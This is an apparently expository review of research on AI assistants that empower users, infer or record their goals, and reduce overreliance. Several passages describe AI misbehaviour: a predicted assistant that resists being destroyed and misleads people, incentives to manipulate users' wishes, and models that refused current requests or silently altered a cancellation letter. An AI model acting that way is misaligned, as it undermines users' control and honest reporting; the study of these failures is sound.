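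If every action has one certain result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. Someone with four buttons that open four different doors has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If all four buttons open the same door, they have log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore has to make new outcomes possible for people, not just give them more buttons to press. In another example from Du and colleagues, a robot controls four doors. It opens two and ignores the other two, because one is too small for the person to fit through and the other leads somewhere they can already go.

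### Early tests in games

Du and colleagues compared this kind of help with goal inference in a simulation on a small grid. Heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person who was trying to reach a particular square, and an assistant could move the blocks. The table shows the results of 100 trials in which the person started in the centre.

| Method | Reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
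|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidate goals including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Goal inference, two candidate goals without the right one | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate goal | 50% | 2.3 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no more evidence about the goal, and both were stuck. The empowerment assistant had no list of goals that could be wrong, but it took nearly twice as many steps as goal inference did when given a short, correct list.

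In a second experiment, 20 people played *Lunar Lander*, a difficult video game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. A program shared the controls but couldn't see the flags. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary version of the program and 33% of the time with one whose training also rewarded empowerment. The second version had learned to slow and steady the craft, which made it easier to steer.

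The experiment shows that empowerment can make an assistant more helpful, but it didn't test empowerment alone, because training rewarded both versions for successful landings. The researchers also used a rough estimate of empowerment, based on how widely the craft's position varied after random moves, because the exact calculation was too slow.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that this kind of estimate broke down in more complicated settings. They used successor representations, learned summaries of the states likely to follow from a situation. Their program predicts future states with and without knowing the person's latest action, and the difference between the predictions shows how much the action mattered. This measures "effective empowerment", the influence people have when they behave as they normally do, rather than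 the most they could have.

They tested the method in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated cook. In a cramped kitchen, their assistant scored 91, compared with 69 for one that acted at random, 39 for one that inferred the cook's rewards, and 5 for one that used the older empowerment estimate. In another kitchen, the assistant followed the cook's lead, although this wasn't obviously the quickest way to make soup. It waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full.

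Myers and colleagues also proved that effective empowerment can guarantee people a minimum level of success on average. The proof assumes that goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen and that people can eventually reach any state. Real goals are much more concentrated, so the guarantee may not hold for them.

### Completing only what is predictable

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. Its method, Empower, trains an assistant to complete the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice. Empower prepares each training example in four steps.

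1. It takes a finished program and cuts it at a random point.
2. A language model reads the text before the cut and estimates the probability of each token, or fragment of text, that came next.
3. The method multiplies these probabilities together and keeps the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. The assistant learns to produce that continuation and then stop.

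In symbols, the method chooses the largest length i for which

−log₂ P(next i tokens | text so far) < η

This is the same as requiring a probability above 2^(−η). Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.30. The joint probability of the first three is 0.90, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0.27. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant would learn to suggest the first three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

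The reasoning is that predictable text carries little information about what a program will become, so programmers give up little control by not typing it. But predictability is a rough proxy for empowerment. A variable's name may be hard to predict but make no difference to the program. And if most programmers make an important choice the same way, it may be easy to predict, and the assistant would then make it for them.

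In the user study, 18 people each worked on one of two short programming problems. They worked for 25 minutes without help, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, and did not know which was which. One assistant was a small language model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
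|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Empower's acceptance rate was therefore 31% higher, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. This is good evidence that people like an assistant that interrupts less and avoids overly long suggestions, but weaker evidence that Empower helped them more. The figures imply that each person accepted about 17 of Empower's suggestions and 21 of the other model's. Empower's were also usually shorter, which left less to delete. Ellis and colleagues don't report whether people solved more problems with it.

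The assistant in the study also left fewer choices to the programmer than the description of the method suggests. Participants in a pilot had preferred η = 4, which sets the threshold at a probability of one in sixteen. A continuation could include three 50/50 choices, for a total probability of one in eight, and still qualify. In the example above, the assistant would have learned to suggest the fourth token too.

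The researchers separately tested Empower on 554 competition problems, with language models playing the programmer. Here η was 0.32, which puts the threshold at about 80%. When one model played the programmer, 17–18% of solutions were correct with Empower, compared with 7–10% with the best alternative assistant. With a larger model, the figures were 22–28% and 17–20%. The abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned alternative, but the paper's tables show gains near that size for only one of the three assistant models.

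These simulated programmers accepted between 32% and 67% of Empower's suggestions, while real people accepted 8%. The thresholds differed, but such a large gap suggests the simulations poorly predict how people use the assistant. All the tests used competition-style problems, which also have a fixed goal. Ellis and colleagues expect the method to work for agents, which could take predictable actions and leave other decisions to the user, but they haven't tested this.

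### When more options don't help

Empowerment counts every difference a person can make, including differences nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant can maximise a person's empowerment and still leave them unable to achieve any goal they might have.

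In one example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can let the person pursue the goals, or it can block them and give the person a board of seven useless switches. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences of events, or 9 bits. Without the block, the person can reach one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or none, which gives 13 sequences, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore choose the board, and adding switches would raise the board's score further.

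The researchers designed this case to make empowerment fail, and few real assistants will be in a position to offer someone a useless switchboard. But the researchers also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments where every outcome was a possible goal. Ranking situations by empowerment gave results that agreed only moderately with ranking them by how achievable the goals were, with a rank correlation of 0.58.

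A person can also have too many useful options. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that allows for this by estimating how likely the person is to attain each possible goal if they pursue it:

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum covers every possible goal g. C(g) is the probability that the person attains g, reduced if doing so takes longer, and ζ is a number above 1 that gives more weight to reliable success. The researchers suggest setting ζ to 2.

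Suppose someone choosing from a menu is 20 times as likely to pick the item they want as any one of the others. If we ignore delays, the two measures give these results.

| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the one they want | Empowerment | Heitzig and Potham's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 2.0 bits | 1.6 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 4.2 bits | 2.4 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 6.6 bits | 1.5 bits |

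Empowerment keeps rising as the menu gets longer, but Heitzig and Potham's measure is highest at 19 items. Their analysis also predicts that an assistant using this measure would sometimes ask for confirmation, since people give orders by mistake, and would make binding commitments so that people could plan around it. Two other predictions are less welcome: the assistant would usually stop people from destroying it, and it might mislead them about one another's behaviour if that helped them attain their goals. These predictions come from simple models and informal reasoning, and Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested them.

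Their measure also brings back the problem of listing possible goals. The assistant doesn't have to commit to one goal that may be wrong, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that the measure's values depend on which goals are listed. If the list leaves out Joan's book of interviews, an assistant that makes the interviews easier gets no credit for it.

Some goals involve giving up options. Myers and colleagues point out that a family with a child has fewer choices of holiday, yet nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children. *Lunar Lander* is a simpler example. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight in training, the program stopped the player from landing and kept the craft hovering, because a hovering craft can still go anywhere. Joan's book has the same difficulty, because every chapter she finishes rules out other versions.

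Help that suits any goal may be weak help for a particular one. An index would let Tom search his four boxes of papers, but he still wouldn't know what to do with them. Du and colleagues concluded that goal inference works better when the possible goals are few and known, and suggested combining it with help that doesn't depend on guessing the goal. Heitzig and Potham describe one way to do this, in which the assistant weights every goal equally at first and gives some more weight as it learns about the person. Updating these weights faster would make it more like the assistant in an assistance game, but also more vulnerable to wrong guesses.

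### One person's options and another's

An assistant can increase its user's options by reducing somebody else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team can't find a place to meet. The assistant can do this without intending any harm, because its objective leaves out the rest of the team.

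The researchers tested this in small simulated grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They counted how often the bystander had less empowerment with a trained assistant than with one that acted at random. Each percentage in the table comes from 100 layouts.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
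| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts, the assistant stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In others, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left them there because moving the box didn't help the user.

The empowerment assistant did better here than the goal-inferring one, at least when the assistants were powerful. The researchers suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and learned to stop them. The empowerment assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze them. Even so, it left the bystander worse off in more than a quarter of the layouts.

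Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Across 106 layouts where the user-only version had harmed the bystander, the new version significantly increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user achieved significantly less. The assistant would also need to know what each bystander could do, which is unrealistic in a busy office.

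A simple sum can also favour people who already have the most options. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that protects those with the least:

total = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power)

The sum covers everyone affected, and ξ sets how heavily the formula penalizes inequality. With ξ at 1, the total is 2 when two people have 3 bits each. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the total falls to about 0.9, although the bits still add up to 6. The researchers acknowledge that some of their assumptions about inequality may seem extreme. A user who pays for an assistant may also object if it holds back for the sake of strangers.

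These bystanders were simulated on grids of only five squares by five, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real assistants harm third parties. *Who's in Charge?* studied disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots but left the effects of one user's AI on other users for future work.

### Does the pressure on aims go away?

An assistant that holds no belief about a person's goal can't gradually make that belief come true. Training without user ratings removes the reward for steering people towards whatever they will rate highly. Empowerment could therefore weaken two of the causes of changed goals, but it doesn't clearly remove either.

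Empower still relies on guesses about what the programmer will do next. Ellis and colleagues even instructed their assistant to "try to infer what the human wants the next piece of code to be". The training limits how far the assistant acts on a guess.

Effective empowerment may also create an incentive to influence people. Someone who always does the same thing in a given situation has zero effective empowerment there, even if they are getting everything they want, because a fully predictable action carries no information. An assistant that maximised the measure could therefore increase it by making a decided person waver. This follows from the definition, but none of these experiments tested for it.

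Empower may do little about uneven ability, the cause of Joan's drift. Language models usually predict text better when they were trained on a lot of text like it, so Empower would probably complete more of a common project than of an unusual one. Suppose Joan is choosing between two chapters of 3,000 words. The assistant can complete 40% of a chapter based on newspapers, which is full of dates, official titles and stock phrases, but only 10% of a chapter written the way her neighbours talked. She would have to type 1,800 words for the first and 2,700 for the second. The newspaper chapter would take a third less typing, even though the assistant hasn't guessed her goal or suggested a subject.

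This is an argument rather than a finding. Ellis and colleagues assigned participants a problem, so their study couldn't show whether the assistant affected what people chose to write. The effect might also be small, because typing is a minor part of writing a book and even a very unusual program contains plenty of routine code. A good model might also get better at predicting dialect after seeing a few pages of it.

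Empower might protect unusual work in one respect. An assistant that always offers something would suggest standard phrases for Joan's dialect chapter, and she might accept them when she was tired. One that stopped when it was unsure would leave her to write the sentence herself. She would face less pressure from bad suggestions, but the newspaper chapter would still be easier to write.

Researchers could test the argument by measuring how much text Empower completes in common and unusual projects of similar difficulty, then letting people choose between such projects with or without the assistant. If Empower completed more text in the common projects, and people with access to it chose those projects more often than people without it, it would be influencing people's goals without inferring them.

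## How should an assistant ask about goals and show its assumptions?

An assistant that has to guess what someone wants can check its guess by asking them. In January, Joan's assistant could have asked what her book was for, and she would have described the interviews. By April she might have answered differently, and an assistant that kept only her latest answer could not have compared the two. What an assistant remembers about a person's goals therefore matters as well as what it asks.

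### A record of aims that people can edit

Microsoft researchers Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) proposed in November, in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, that assistants for office work should keep a lasting record of a person's goals, which the person can read and change. They argue that assistants can now draw on people's documents and messages but usually lack the reasons behind a task. Earlier that year, two of the researchers reviewed commercial tools and found that the tools help people track goals but not put them into words (Tankelevitch and Rintel, 2026, *Goals as First-Class Abstractions in Human-AI Collaboration*).

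The proposed record is a graph, a set of entries joined by links. A "why" link leads from an entry to the broader aim it serves, and a "how" link leads from an aim to the steps towards it. A step can serve several aims, and there can be several ways to reach each aim. Each entry can also state the outcome, who is responsible, who else is involved, when it has to happen and where the work takes place. If one of these details is missing, the assistant may have reason to ask about it.

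Each entry also shows whether the person or the program proposed it, whether the person has endorsed it, how it has changed, and whether the person is still pursuing it. In April, part of Joan's record might look like this:

| Entry | Why | Who proposed it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record how people on the street lived and talked | (main aim) | Joan, January | Endorsed |
| Interview a dozen neighbours | To record how they lived and talked | Joan, January | Endorsed, unfinished |
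| Find out what happened in the bakery fire | For a chapter in which three neighbours tell the story | Joan, January | Finished |
| Write a history based on newspapers | Unknown | Assistant, April, from her searches | Inferred, not endorsed |

The last line would have looked right to Joan in April if she had read it alone, but reading it beside the January entries would have shown her a change she had never decided on. The "when" question would help too, by showing that the interviews have a deadline and the newspapers don't. The record would also show who proposed what, which CoTrace has to reconstruct from old conversations.

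For each request, an assistant would find only the entries in the record that the request might serve, use them to shape its help, and show any assumption that substantially changed the answer. Molinaro and colleagues think questions matter most when the plausible interpretations would commit the person to very different things. The assistant can give Joan the date of the fire without asking anything, but it should ask how she wants to arrange the book before drafting a table of contents, because choosing newspaper events or neighbours' stories would change the book from the first page on.

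The researchers haven't tested the proposal, and they describe several difficulties with it. Goals are about what people want to happen next, but most of the evidence is about what they have already done. People would soon tire of approving every update, and exploratory work may need goals that stay vague. The assistant also might not act on the record, even if it is accurate.

The record would also gather scattered facts about a person into one place where others could read them. An employer could use it to see who had lost interest in a project, or to judge staff by goals a program had guessed. Molinaro and colleagues want limits on who can see each goal, and they don't want inferred goals to be automatically treated as endorsed. They warn that such records could become a way to define and monitor what workers should pursue. Separating inferred from endorsed goals protects people from an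 assistant's mistakes, but it could make monitoring worse, because a manager with access would see what employees say they want next to what their behaviour suggests.

### Life goals from a week of screenshots

Tempo, a program that Sapkota, Jörke and colleagues (2026) describe in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, builds something close to this record by watching a person's screen. A language model sorts what it sees into four levels:

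- operations, such as a click or a scroll
- actions, which are short sequences with a single purpose
- activities, which are recurring patterns of action
- strivings, which are lasting pursuits, such as keeping up family ties from abroad

Before the program starts, the user answers twelve questions about their life, none of which asks for their goals. Afterwards, the user can reword, merge, move or remove what the program has inferred, and the program must keep those edits in later rounds.

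Fourteen people ran Tempo on their own computers for a week and then rated its conclusions from −3 to 3. The strivings averaged 1.25 for accuracy, and 80% of them scored at least 1. Simpler versions of the program scored almost as well on accuracy, but the twelve answers made individual strivings fit people's priorities better, and the four levels made the whole set more representative. Of two versions without the twelve answers, the one with the levels scored 0.79 on whether the set reflected what mattered to people rather than what they happened to do, and the one without the levels scored 0.07.

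The levels also made mistakes easier to trace. When participants could follow the program's reasoning from level to level, 93% thought it was clear enough, compared with 43% when they saw each striving beside raw screenshots. The strivings differed between the two displays, which may explain part of the gap.

Some people still accepted flattering strivings without looking at the evidence. Others found errors but couldn't fix them. One participant could tell that a striving was wrong but didn't know the right one, and wanted a few options to choose from. Tempo also gave too much weight to some of the twelve answers. "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer," one person objected. Some people changed their behavior because they were being watched, and one blocked WhatsApp for the week, so the program may have recorded how they wanted to behave rather than how they usually do.

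Sapkota and colleagues also built a prototype coach that looks for pursuits that are getting less time. When the lead author tried it before a deadline, it flagged that time for personal relationships was shrinking. A coach like this might detect that Joan's interviews had stopped, but it would give the same warning if she had spent the month interviewing neighbours in person with her computer off. Participants said that health, relationships and other offline parts of their lives were central to their goals, yet little of this appeared in the data.

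### Giving people something to react to

Questions are of little use to people who don't yet know what they want. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a personal essay with "a unique tone" but can't say which tone. They find out only after reading one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant. The paper presents a method for training language models to offer options while a person's wishes are vague and to carry out the task once those wishes are clear.

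The training uses a simulated user whose wishes form a tree, which a language model derives from an existing story, article or drawing. A branch might run from "includes an animal" to "includes a pet" to "includes a cat". The simulated user starts with only the vaguest wishes and can't mention the others until it discovers them. "What kind of pet?" therefore gets no useful answer, but a draft with a cat in it reveals the wish for a cat. Related options that miss the mark can also help, as they do for people. Each reply earns a reward:

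reward = number of wishes newly discovered − penalty for length

The penalty is never more than 1, so it can't outweigh the discovery of a wish.

The researchers trained two small models and tested them on new simulated users. In creative writing, the best version of one model scored 45.2% for discovery, compared with 39.0% for the same model without the training but with instructions to help people explore. The other model gained nothing in technical writing. Seventy-five people then wrote a story, poem or essay with a trained model, an ordinary one, or an ordinary one with those instructions. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model and 72% for the ordinary model with instructions. If the groups were of equal size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. Participants praised the trained model's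 suggestions, and some thought it had anticipated their wishes, but others found the options overwhelming.

In the simulation, the tree exists before the conversation starts, so the model can only uncover wishes that are already there. The researchers acknowledge that people with no initial direction may form their wishes from whatever the assistant brings up, which gives it more influence over them. A developer who trained on real conversations would have no such tree. If the reward counted every new wish that people expressed, it would reward the model equally for creating a wish and for uncovering one, which would give the model an incentive to influence what people want.

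The simulated user also never abandons a wish, so it cannot drift as Joan did. The researchers checked this assumption against the 75 real conversations and found a genuine reversal in only four. But those conversations were about short writing tasks, and a book takes much longer.

This method could help Tom with his boxes of family papers. If the assistant asked what he wanted to make, he would have no answer, but he could react to sample pages from a family tree, a memoir and a book of his grandmother's recipes. The samples would have to be equally good. If the family tree looked polished and the memoir was clumsy, Tom might think he was choosing a project when he was comparing how well the assistant had made each sample.

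### Sharing out a plan

In *Cocoa* (2024, presented at a conference in 2026), Feng, Pu and colleagues let people divide a plan between themselves and an agent. They first interviewed nine doctoral students, who welcomed help with finding and understanding papers but wanted to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. One worried about "feeling enough ownership" if an AI made the important decisions.

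In Cocoa, a researcher highlights a question in a project document, and the agent proposes several plans for answering it. The researcher picks one, edits the steps, and assigns each to the agent or to themselves. The agent works through its steps and stops when it reaches one assigned to the researcher. The researcher can correct the result of any step and change the rest of the plan as they learn more.

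Sixteen researchers tried both Cocoa and an ordinary chat interface on open questions from their own projects, with the same agent behind each. They found Cocoa easier to steer and about as easy to use. Seven researchers then used Cocoa for a week in their daily work and valued being able to divide the steps explicitly. The comparison with chat doesn't show which of Cocoa's features made it easier to steer, because the chat interface had no editable plan.

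A shared plan could keep Joan's interviews visible. "Interview the baker's niece" would be her step, and the agent would wait for her at that step. But Cocoa also replaces later steps when an edit changes a plan's direction. If Joan changed an early step from interviews to newspapers, Cocoa might remove the later interviews because they no longer fit.

Tempo, DiscoverLLM and Cocoa suit different kinds of goals. Cocoa helps people who can judge a plan when they see one, and DiscoverLLM helps those who need to see a draft first. Both deal with a single task, while Tempo is meant to identify aims that last for years and relies much more on guesswork. None of the studies measured whether people kept to their goals afterwards, or whether the system had changed those goals.

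### Goals that an AI wrote

An assistant could write a person's goals itself instead of asking about them, probably in clearer language than the person would use. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 470 adults in the United States, who each wrote at least 100 words about the past year. Half then wrote three goals of their own. The others retyped, word for word, three goals that a language model had drawn from their writing, so that both groups did some typing. Two weeks later, 332 participants reported what they had done.

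| Measure | Wrote their own goals | AI wrote the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the goals (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Feeling of ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| "Reflects what I truly want" (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Acted on at least two of the three goals | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The quality score came from another language model, which checked whether goals were specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. Human raters who judged a sample agreed that the AI's goals were better. But people who had written their own goals remembered them more accurately and acted on more of them. The loss of ownership was greatest among people with little confidence in their abilities. The researchers think these people are also the most likely to ask an AI for help.

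Chi and colleagues conclude that people were less motivated because the goals didn't feel like their own. Their analysis attributes about a third of the difference in action to ownership. The goals may also have been wrong for them. The model had only a short account of the past year, written in answer to questions that deliberately avoided goals, while people writing for themselves could draw on everything they knew about their lives. The low score for "reflects what I truly want" fits either explanation. Researchers could separate the two by having an AI reword goals that people had already chosen. If motivation still fell, the wording would matter as well as the choice.

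The experiment also tested an extreme form of help, since people couldn't change or reject the AI's goals, and it relied on their own reports of what they did. Even so, the difference in action is large enough that designers should be wary of having an AI write people's goals for them. Chi and colleagues recommend starting from the user's draft and letting the AI suggest revisions. They didn't test this, and in an earlier study they cite, a chatbot helped people write better goals without making them more committed to those goals.

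The results suggest that a person's approval of a goal record may mean little if it takes one click. Joan could accept "Write a history based on newspapers" as easily as participants retyped a sentence they hadn't chosen. If the assistant asked her to describe the book in her own words, it would learn more, and she might notice that she wanted to mention the neighbours.

### What people can't easily tell an assistant

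Every question takes time and attention. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on interruptions, which found that people lost less time and felt less frustrated when offers of help came at natural breaks in their work. An assistant should therefore ask Joan about the book when she finishes a chapter or starts an outline, not in the middle of a search.

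A question that suggests answers is quicker to answer, but the suggestions affect the reply. In *SPEAR*, a paper on how people and agents can reach a shared understanding, Long and Chilton (2026) recommend that an agent state its interpretation as a proposal. An agent asked for a convenient flight might name an airport, a price limit and a range of departure times, and ask whether they would do. The traveller could reply that another airport would be fine if it saved at least $100. The proposal exposes assumptions that an open question would leave hidden. But it also directs attention to airports and prices, so a traveller who might have preferred the train may not think of it.

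But without suggestions, people may overlook goals that matter to them. Molinaro and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Bond and colleagues in which people often failed to list objectives that they later recognised as important. A sensible compromise would be to let people answer in their own words first and then show them possibilities they may have missed. For example, Joan could say what she wanted from the book before the assistant brought up the newspapers.

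People can also be wrong about what they want help with. Lai and colleagues described 16 emails that varied in urgency, effort, the importance of the sender, and whether they were routine. They showed 50 people 15 pairs each and asked which email in each pair they would rather have AI help with. Afterwards, participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but on average it had no effect on their choices. The effort of writing the email mattered most. A rule based on people's stated priorities predicted 57.7% of the choices, compared with 61.3% for one based on how they had actually chosen.

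The contrast is smaller than it first looks because people ranked effort almost as high as urgency, with average ranks of 2.18 and 2.06. Urgency may also have had opposite effects that cancelled out. Participants seemed to favour help with urgent emails if they were routine but not if they were unusual, although this pattern was not statistically significant. They were also choosing between descriptions of emails rather than using an assistant.

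Lai and colleagues conclude that writing assistants should use people's behaviour, rather than surveys, to learn when to offer help. That may be good advice for emails, but it is risky for larger goals, because behaviour is better evidence of which help people find convenient than of what they want the help for. Joan's behaviour in the spring showed that she wanted newspaper reports, and an assistant that relied on it would have missed the plan she had described in January.

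### When memory holds people to an earlier plan

Joan might also change her mind for good reasons, and an assistant that remembers her old plan could then get in the way. *When History Overrides Intent* tested this with six language models. In one test, each model and a simulated executive discussed for ten rounds whether removing an employee had been right. The executive then changed course and asked for a letter or announcement to carry out the new decision. The models failed to provide it in 73 of 270 runs. Five of the models also received the same requests without the earlier discussion, and they complied all 130 times.

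Some models provided the document but altered it. To see how people would respond, the researcher ran an experiment with 360 participants and an assistant with scripted replies. The participants had backed an investment, then decided to withdraw, and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling it. In one group of 60, the assistant supplied a letter that only suspended the investment and didn't point out the change. Forty-five people sent it, including 11 who later said they still wanted to cancel. The group's ratings of how much the assistant questioned their decision were no higher than those of people who had received the right letter.

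Asking openly avoided this problem. In another group, the assistant first asked whether people wanted to hear its view, and every letter they sent was the right one. However, only 60.7% sent a letter, compared with 88.3% of those whose assistant simply complied. Some of this drop may have been useful hesitation, since even with the compliant assistant, 43.3% of people said at the end that they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it.

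The paper recommends that assistants follow the current instruction and disclose any departure from it outside the document. It also recommends that they ask questions only when a decision is important enough to justify the delay. The experiments covered history within one conversation, so they don't show whether memories from months earlier would have the same effect.

With people's permission, an assistant can use its memory to hold them to an earlier plan. The paper describes a programmer who wanted to learn and had told an assistant not to write complete code. When he later asked for some, it reminded him of the rule and declined, and he was delighted. Joan could also ask for reminders about the interviews in January. Her request would be a better reason for the assistant to mention them than its own theory about what she really wants.

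Long and Chilton warn that an agent can also treat a temporary choice as a lasting preference. In their example, a traveller uses a personal card because the company's account isn't working, and the agent keeps proposing it on later trips. They suggest that once the account works, the agent should ask whether to switch back, and that it should say plainly when it has not saved a preference. Similarly, Joan might ask for newspapers one week only because a cold keeps her at home, and an assistant that saved this as a lasting preference would have misunderstood her.

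### What Joan's assistant could write

Suppose Joan asks for a table of contents in April. She is at a natural break in her work, and the table will shape the book, so before drafting it the assistant could write: "In January you told me the book was about how your neighbours lived and talked, and you planned a dozen interviews. Lately you've mostly asked me for newspaper reports, though I can't see what you do away from the computer. I'm good at finding those reports and poor at transcribing dialect, so the trouble with the tapes isn't a sign that the interviews aren't worth doing. How would you describe the book now?"

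Joan might reply that she still wants the neighbours in it but can't face another evening of corrections. The assistant could then draft an outline with spaces for the interviews and add: "You could record people now and leave the transcripts until later, or ask someone who knows the dialect to type them. The interviews are more urgent than the newspapers because some of your neighbours may not be here next year. Would you like me to keep the unfinished interviews in the outline? I haven't saved that as a preference."

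Joan already knew the transcripts were poor, so admitting the weakness is not enough. The more useful part of the reply separates recording the neighbours, which is urgent, from transcribing the tapes, which isn't. The line about the neighbours puts some pressure on her, but it is justified because it is true and affects what she should do first. Repeating it every week would be nagging.

Joan might instead reply that she finds the bigamy trial more interesting than anything on the tapes and wants to write about it. The assistant should then draft the newspaper outline, record that she dropped the interviews in April and why, and not bring them up again unless she asks.

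## What reduces overtrust, and at what cost?

The simplest remedy for overtrust is for an assistant to state its weaknesses, as when it tells Joan that it is poor at transcribing dialect. Other remedies make people think before they accept an answer, give them reasons to doubt it, or adjust the help to how much they trust the assistant. Nearly all of these remedies take time or patience, and some make decisions worse.

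*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) is a retitled version of the review that treats overreliance as a behaviour. It describes three judgements behind a decision to rely on a system: how likely the system is to be right, how likely the person is to be right without it, and what they stand to gain or lose. A warning about dialect changes the first judgement. Writing down an answer before seeing the assistant's can change the second, and a quicker way to check the assistant's answer changes the third.

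Such remedies have a mixed record. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. By this measure, a remedy that only makes people more suspicious falls short, because it does not help them follow advice that is right. The remedies improved people's reliance on AI advice in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

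### Stating uncertainty and limits

An assistant can say how sure it is, in words or as a percentage. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) cites earlier research in which people were less likely to accept a wrong answer that began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depended on the phrasing. Stating uncertainty adds almost no work for the reader, but it helps only if the assistant sounds unsure when its answer is more likely to be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues note that it is still hard to compute how likely a language model's answer is to be right.

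In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), bilingual participants saw difficult questions with the opening words of a model's reply and chose whether to rely on it. The researchers estimated the risk of overreliance by multiplying how often a model was overconfident by how often people relied on confident wording. The risk was nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English, so a phrase that is an adequate warning in one language may not be in another.

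Another way to convey uncertainty is to offer two possible answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this with questions that people found hard. Where the AI was right, the two suggestions raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points. The researchers take this contrast as a sign of overreliance, but it may only show that good advice helps more than bad advice, since people did no worse when the AI was wrong than they would have done alone. The researchers also tried splitting each question into smaller tasks so that people never saw the AI's answers. That removed the contrast, but accuracy on the questions the AI got right was only 35.8%, lower than with no help.

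A general description of the assistant can also make people more careful. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on a writing assistant when the researchers presented it as having values. Such a description doesn't interrupt people's work, but relying less helps only people who were relying too much.

### Explanations for and against

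Having an assistant explain its advice may not help people spot its mistakes, and a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. The same paper cites several studies in which explanations alone didn't reduce overreliance, and others in which they increased it.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several ways of displaying a model's output with no assistance. When the model was wrong, showing its verdict and confidence cut the odds that a human rater would be right by about 30%, and showing its verdict with evidence and reasoning cut them by about 54%. Showing the verdict alone had no statistically significant effect, but the estimate was also negative, so the study is better evidence against showing persuasive reasoning than for showing the verdict alone.

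Explanations can help if they make an answer easier to check. Welzel and Vincent describe research in which people relied less on wrong advice when checking the explanation took less effort than solving the problem themselves. In one earlier study, links to sources did better than explanations, because explanations raised trust in right and wrong answers alike. For Joan, a link to the exact moment on the tape would be more useful than a paragraph on why the assistant chose a word, because she could listen for five seconds and decide whether the word was right.

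An assistant can also criticize its own suggestions. *It makes you think* (2025) tested "provocations", short criticisms that appear beside an AI's suggestions and propose alternatives. For example, when a program suggested factors for ranking a shortlist, the provocations described each factor's risks and biases. The researchers concluded that the provocations helped restore critical thinking, but the study had only 24 participants.

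### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are features that make people think before they can continue. An assistant might ask people for their own answer first or make them question its plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two prompts of this kind with 214 people, who each reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans. One prompt asked people to choose a step and say what the AI must have assumed in choosing it. The other asked them to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. Some people got both prompts, and a control group got neither.

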